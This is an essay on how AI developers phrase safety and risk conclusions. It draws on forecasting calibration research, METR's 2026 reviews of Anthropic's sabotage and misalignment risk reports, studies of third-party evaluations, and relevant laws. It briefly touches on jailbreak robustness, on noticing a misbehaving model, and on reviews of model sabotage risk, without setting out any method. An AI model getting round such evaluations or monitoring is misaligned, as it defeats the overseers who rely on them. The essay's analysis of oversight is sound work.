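The best evidence on real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal version of their reports, and outside experts tracked what happened.

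The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.24. Some forecasts were easy, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, but the analysts did well on the harder ones too.

Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they said, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes showed that making each probability more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, would have cut the gap to about 5 points.

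That correction would be dangerous when estimating the risk of rare disasters, because it also turns a 10% chance into zero. It improves the average score by removing doubts that were usually unnecessary, but a government may need to prepare for the one case in which the doubt was justified.

A much larger study found the opposite fault, overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries to judge whether statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

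Much of the difference is probably due to the task. The officials answered a survey quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts worked on their own subjects, consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers. This suggests that review improves calibration, but the Canadian study had no comparison group without review.

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any study of Directive 203, but the officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

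The same advice could harm people who are already too cautious. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises the concern that general warnings against overconfidence will mostly produce underconfidence and less informative reports. Nobody has scored enough of the AI developers' predictions to know which way they err, so there is no basis yet for adjusting all their estimates in one direction.

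Another of Friedman's experiments indirectly supports the standard on alternatives. Half the participants judged one statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and half judged its opposite. The average probabilities for the two statements should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were asked about. If AI developers' staff do the same, they will overestimate the probability that a model is below the threshold unless they also consider the possibility that it isn't.

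### How much accuracy do words throw away?

Directive 203 lets analysts replace a numerical probability with one of seven terms. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, estimated how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts from a US government-sponsored tournament on world events. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the category it would fall into, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

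| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven terms of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels, as when "we judge" means only "more likely than not" | 31.4% | 562% |

Using the official terms reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. Using only three levels reduced it much more, which is a reason not to substitute a confidence level for a probability.

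The percentages for the best forecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the middle of the lowest third, about 17%, raises the error to 0.028, which is about 70 times as much but still small on the Brier scale. For a severe event, though, the difference between 2% and 17% could change what a government does.

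When the researchers used seven equal categories, rounding the most extreme forecasts made the best forecasters much less accurate but slightly improved the typical result across all forecasters. Most people's precision near 0% and 100% therefore added little accuracy. AI developers' claims about catastrophe fall in this part of the scale, so readers have good reason to ask for a record of accurate forecasting before trusting a very small number. Even a good record in the tournament would not be enough, because participants gave whole percentages and couldn't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

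Forecasters can learn to make finer distinctions. In the 2017 preprint of the article, Friedman and colleagues reported that people who had an hour's training or worked in teams gained more from precise numbers, while education and skill with numbers made little difference.

### Which AI predictions can anyone check?

Readers would learn almost nothing from scoring a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, because a year without a catastrophe is almost as likely if the risk is 1% as if it is 0.01%. After such a year, the two estimates would get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both almost perfect.

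Developers also make or imply many predictions that events can test within months. For example, Anthropic's February survey asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If the 16 respondents had given percentages and Anthropic had named someone to decide the outcome, it could have scored their forecasts in the spring and learned how far to trust the next survey.

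Other assurances need rewriting before anyone can score them. The probabilities here are only illustrations.

| Assurance | Checkable prediction | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are robust | 90% chance that outside testers find no universal jailbreak within six months | The testing companies |
| The model is well below the threshold | 80% chance that our next model also stays below it, as defined today | An outside evaluator |
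| Our filters cover all risky use | 95% chance that an audit finds no unfiltered route to the model | An auditor |
| We would notice a misbehaving model | 90% chance that a review of the past six months' transcripts finds no serious incident we missed | An independent reviewer |

If Anthropic had made the filter prediction in February, the gap in its contractors' chats would have counted as a miss. The words "as defined today" matter because Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between its February and August reports.

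A developer that made ten such predictions in each of three reports would have 30 within about a year. If it gave each a 90% chance, it should expect three misses. If the 90% were right and the predictions were independent, the chance of seven or more misses would be less than 3%. If the true figure were 70%, that chance would be about 84%. A year's predictions could therefore reveal serious overconfidence but not a small bias, and they would reveal less if they tended to fail together.

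Mandel and Barnes could not clearly score about 20% of the numerical forecasts in their sample, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. A prediction that a safeguard "will hold" has the same problem unless the developer states who will attack it, how hard, and what counts as a breach.

A developer could also get a good score by predicting only what is nearly certain. To prevent this, an outside body could choose the questions, as the government sponsor did in the forecasting tournament. It could also compare developers' scores with those of people who have only public information.

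A developer with an excellent record of predicting jailbreaks and test scores could still be wrong about how likely a jailbreak is to lead to a catastrophe, which those predictions don't test. But a poor record would count strongly against the developer's rating, because a developer that misjudges its own safeguards is unlikely to judge the dangers that depend on them well.

### Hedging, ritual and false precision

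Critics of explicit probabilities worry that analysts will protect themselves by staying near 50%. The evidence is mixed. The Canadian analysts gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%, although they were more underconfident on important subjects. About a quarter of the Dutch trainees' assessments were 50–50, but only 28% of those events happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, whereas forecasting 28% for each of those events would have earned a better score of about 0.20. Scoring therefore penalizes this kind of hedging. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014) mentions that scoring could also let managers reward accuracy in promotions.

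Analysts are harder to prove wrong when they use vague words. In the Canadian sample, about 16% of forecasts had no number because the analyst had used a term such as "could" or "might". Researchers can ask readers to supply the missing number, but it may reflect the readers' views more than the analyst's. When Stastny and Lehner did this with US intelligence reports, the numbers correlated strongly with the readers' own opinions, according to the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*.

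The complaint about ritual has more support. Several of Marcoci's assessors described grading as box-ticking. One thought the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noted that a report could score highly without answering the question. They also felt they had to penalise a bad explanation of a probability more than a missing one, which could teach analysts to write less.

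AI developers could fall into the same habit by attaching "moderate confidence", which has no agreed definition, to every conclusion. Requiring a specific reason makes this harder, since "because most experts tested an earlier version" can't truthfully be copied into a report where it doesn't apply. But a developer graded only on whether a reason is present will soon learn to supply one. Scoring predictions is a better defence, because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on how well the report followed the format.

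The objection about false precision is right that a number can look more solid than the judgment behind it, especially for an unprecedented event. But words don't prevent overconfidence. Statements that the officials in Friedman's study called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Vague words can also hide a number that the writer already has. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated in 1961 that an invasion of Cuba by exiles had about a 30% chance of success. The chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good and approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion. If the chiefs had said "about 30%", they would still have been imprecise, but Kennedy would have known that they expected the plan to fail.

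The hardest objection to answer is that good wording can make poor evidence look stronger. A developer could state a likelihood, explain its confidence and describe its sources while relying on a weak test or leaving out an unfavourable one. If the sources are described honestly, readers can recognise the weak test, since "an internal survey of 16 staff" is hard to mistake for a large trial. But finding omitted results, or gaps in the safeguards that the developer has missed, requires someone outside the company to have access to the underlying records.

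## What holds a developer to the wording of its conclusions?

Very little forces a developer to change the wording of a safety conclusion. Outside reviewers can publish a disagreement and sometimes persuade the developer to revise its text, but they can't require a revision. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a phrase as loose as "very low risk" is hard to prove misleading.

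### What METR could see and who could change its text

METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, and the terms changed from one review to the next. In March, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In return, Anthropic could veto the review or redact sensitive information from it.

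METR had more freedom in two of the year's later publications. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine private evidence about AI agents inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so.

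| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | METR rephrased one minor point |
| May: automated research | The survey questions and other private evidence | Veto | Anthropic did not use the veto |
| May: AI agents at four companies | Internal models, with their reasoning, and private evidence | Approval of which private evidence METR could disclose | METR noted the redactions that mattered |
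| September: Mythos 5.1 | Model access for 10 business days, scores, a questionnaire, an interview | Editing of METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| October: misalignment | The internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| November: speed of AI research | Extensive private data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

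When a developer can veto the publication of an outside review, readers see only the reviews it chose not to block. In March, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it was never published. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and cover only redactions.

The March review is also good evidence that reviewers can change a developer's text before the public relies on it. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR then withdrew two objections it had called significant and six minor ones. But the revised report still stated that "0 of 16 participants" in the staff survey believed Opus 4.6 could soon become a drop-in researcher. METR wrote that this "somewhat overstates the results", because five people had at first answered otherwise.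 Two months later, METR objected to a similar sentence in another Anthropic report.

A system card includes METR's findings alongside Anthropic's own conclusion, but Anthropic can edit the text of those findings. METR has more control over the longer reviews it publishes on its own website. Its two reviews of the August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, long after most readers had seen the headline rating. People who read only Anthropic's documents are therefore most likely to see the outside opinion that Anthropic had the most power to change.

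### Anthropic's new terms for evaluators

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

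These terms are much better for readers than a veto, but they have hardly been tested. METR had started its November assessment in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The published examples of the new categories don't show whether Anthropic could still remove the same evidence.

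Payment is a separate problem. Under Anthropic's own criteria, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. None of this shows that Accenture would soften a finding.

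Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Developers can also still choose their reviewers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

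### Do companies act on outside findings?

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluations. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in those reports, 211 were unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard.

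The risk met the researchers' criteria for "significant" in 179 of those. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company in 154 of these cases (86%). The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed a problem quietly would be counted the same as one that did nothing, so the 86% does not mean that companies ignored 154 dangers. This limits what the figure can show about whether models became safer, but it matters much less for judging whether outsiders can tell.

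The study also doesn't measure whether developers corrected their wording. The examples in its definition are model changes, safeguards and access restrictions, so Anthropic's revisions in March would probably not have counted. A study of wording would compare the developer's text before and after each review, which is possible only when reviewers publish their objections to the earlier draft, as METR did in March and May.

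### Levels of assurance for an audit

Readers also need to know how much checking was done when a report says "independently evaluated". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They define an audit as more than a model test, because the auditor uses private information to verify the company's claims and compares the company's practices with its own policies, with regulations and with good practice elsewhere.

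| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about one system | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
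| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not put undue pressure on its conclusions. Each finding would also state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. That rule would have suspended the February rating for known weapons when the unfiltered contractor chats were discovered, until someone reassessed it.

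An assurance level describes the audit, not the model, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. A developer that advertised "AAL-2" without the findings would create another misleading headline. The label would be most useful beside the conclusion, where it could serve as a source descriptor.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a strong objection to auditing headline ratings, because an auditor can check whether filters covered every chat but can't check a rating of "very low" unless the developer has defined it. The auditor can still ask whether the evidence would support any reasonable meaning of the term, as METR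 did in its reviews.

### What California's law bans

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require developers to use particular wording for the results or to give a probability.

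The law bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

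The exception covers a developer only if it sincerely believed its rating and had a sensible basis for it. A developer that privately thought the danger was greater would not qualify, even if it had respectable evidence for the rating.

The law works best against plain falsehoods. If a developer states that its filters cover every user when it knows they don't, the state can prove that the claim was false and that the developer knew it. Honest mistakes are less clear. Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms when it rated the risk from known weapons in February, and a court would have to decide whether that oversight was reasonable. If a conclusion is true but poorly supported, the state would have to show that it misled readers, for example by implying stronger evidence than the developer had. A risk rating of "low" with no definition is the hardest conclusion to challenge.

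Another difficulty is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers smaller disasters than Anthropic's February ratings did. It includes any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. The ratings concerned disasters on a global scale, so a rating could be right about those but wrong about an attack that kills 60 people. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so statements about a capable model trained with fewer appear to fall outside the ban.

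Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The prospect of an investigation, with its publicity and demands for documents, probably deters companies more than the fine does.

Two less prominent provisions help with evidence that outsiders can't see. A developer that redacts a published safety document must say what kind of redaction it made and why, and must keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities. An employee who knows that a published rating contradicts the internal evidence could therefore report the contradiction to the attorney general.

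### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it mainly adds a second enforcer rather than a new standard for wording. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to explain more of their reasoning. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, they must then give the European Commission's AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins the company has allowed, so calling a risk "very low" without explanation would not be enough. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

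The code also requires the developer to include in its model report any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and to leave those evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Officials would then see any disagreement alongside the developer's conclusion. The public may not see it, because signatories only have to publish a summary of the model report, and only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

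The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be up to $300 million. EU law therefore restricts what a developer tells officials more tightly than it restricts the headline conclusion that most people read.

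### The FTC inquiry and other complaints

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of making a false safety statement.

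The inquiry matters for wording because the FTC's long-standing policy treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that would affect their choices. A misleading headline can still be deceptive when the fine print is accurate. This standard fits summaries that omit a report's caveats better than a test of whether the whole document is accurate. The FTC would have to show that the claim met this definition, but not that anyone relied on it. That is easier to show for a launch announcement than for a passage deep in a risk report.

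The clearest complaint about a developer's safety wording came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute is over what OpenAI had promised, and clearer drafting would have prevented much of it. No court appears to have ruled on it, or on the wording of any developer's risk rating.

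### Does liability make developers vaguer?

A cautious lawyer might well tell a developer to write "low" rather than "below 1 in 1,000". A number gives an opponent a specific claim to attack, while US courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. OpenAI's reply to The Midas Project also shows that ambiguity can be a useful defence.

Frank statements about risk can also be used against a developer in court. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued several developers to block further work on the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal. Such suits give developers a reason to publish less. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so Anthropic might still comply if it replaced a report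 of more than 100 pages with a few paragraphs.

On the other hand, defined terms can protect an honest author. Suppose a developer thinks that each of 20 safeguards has a 95% chance of surviving six months of attacks, independently of the others. If it writes "this safeguard will hold" about each of them, the chance that at least one statement proves false is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the developer writes "95% likely to hold" instead, it has predicted one failure among the 20. A developer that also records its evidence and doubts can more easily show that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

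Vague opinions also carry legal risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe the risk is very low" might mislead in the same way if the developer had hardly investigated the risk. Courts don't have to read SB 53 like securities law, but the reasoning in *Omnicare* is easy to apply to it.

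Nobody seems to have measured whether SB 53 has changed how developers write. Anthropic's long risk reports of 2026 all appeared after the law took effect, which counts against the prediction that liability would quickly silence developers. But Anthropic is one company with its own reasons to publish, and no developer has yet paid a penalty for a safety statement.

A developer with good evidence benefits most from the protection that defined terms give. A developer with weak evidence gains more from staying vague, and current US law lets developers choose. Legislators could change that by limiting the good-faith exception to developers that define their risk terms and state the main evidence for each rating. Those developers would still be protected if an honest estimate turned out to be wrong, but a developer that rated a risk "very low" without defining the term would not.
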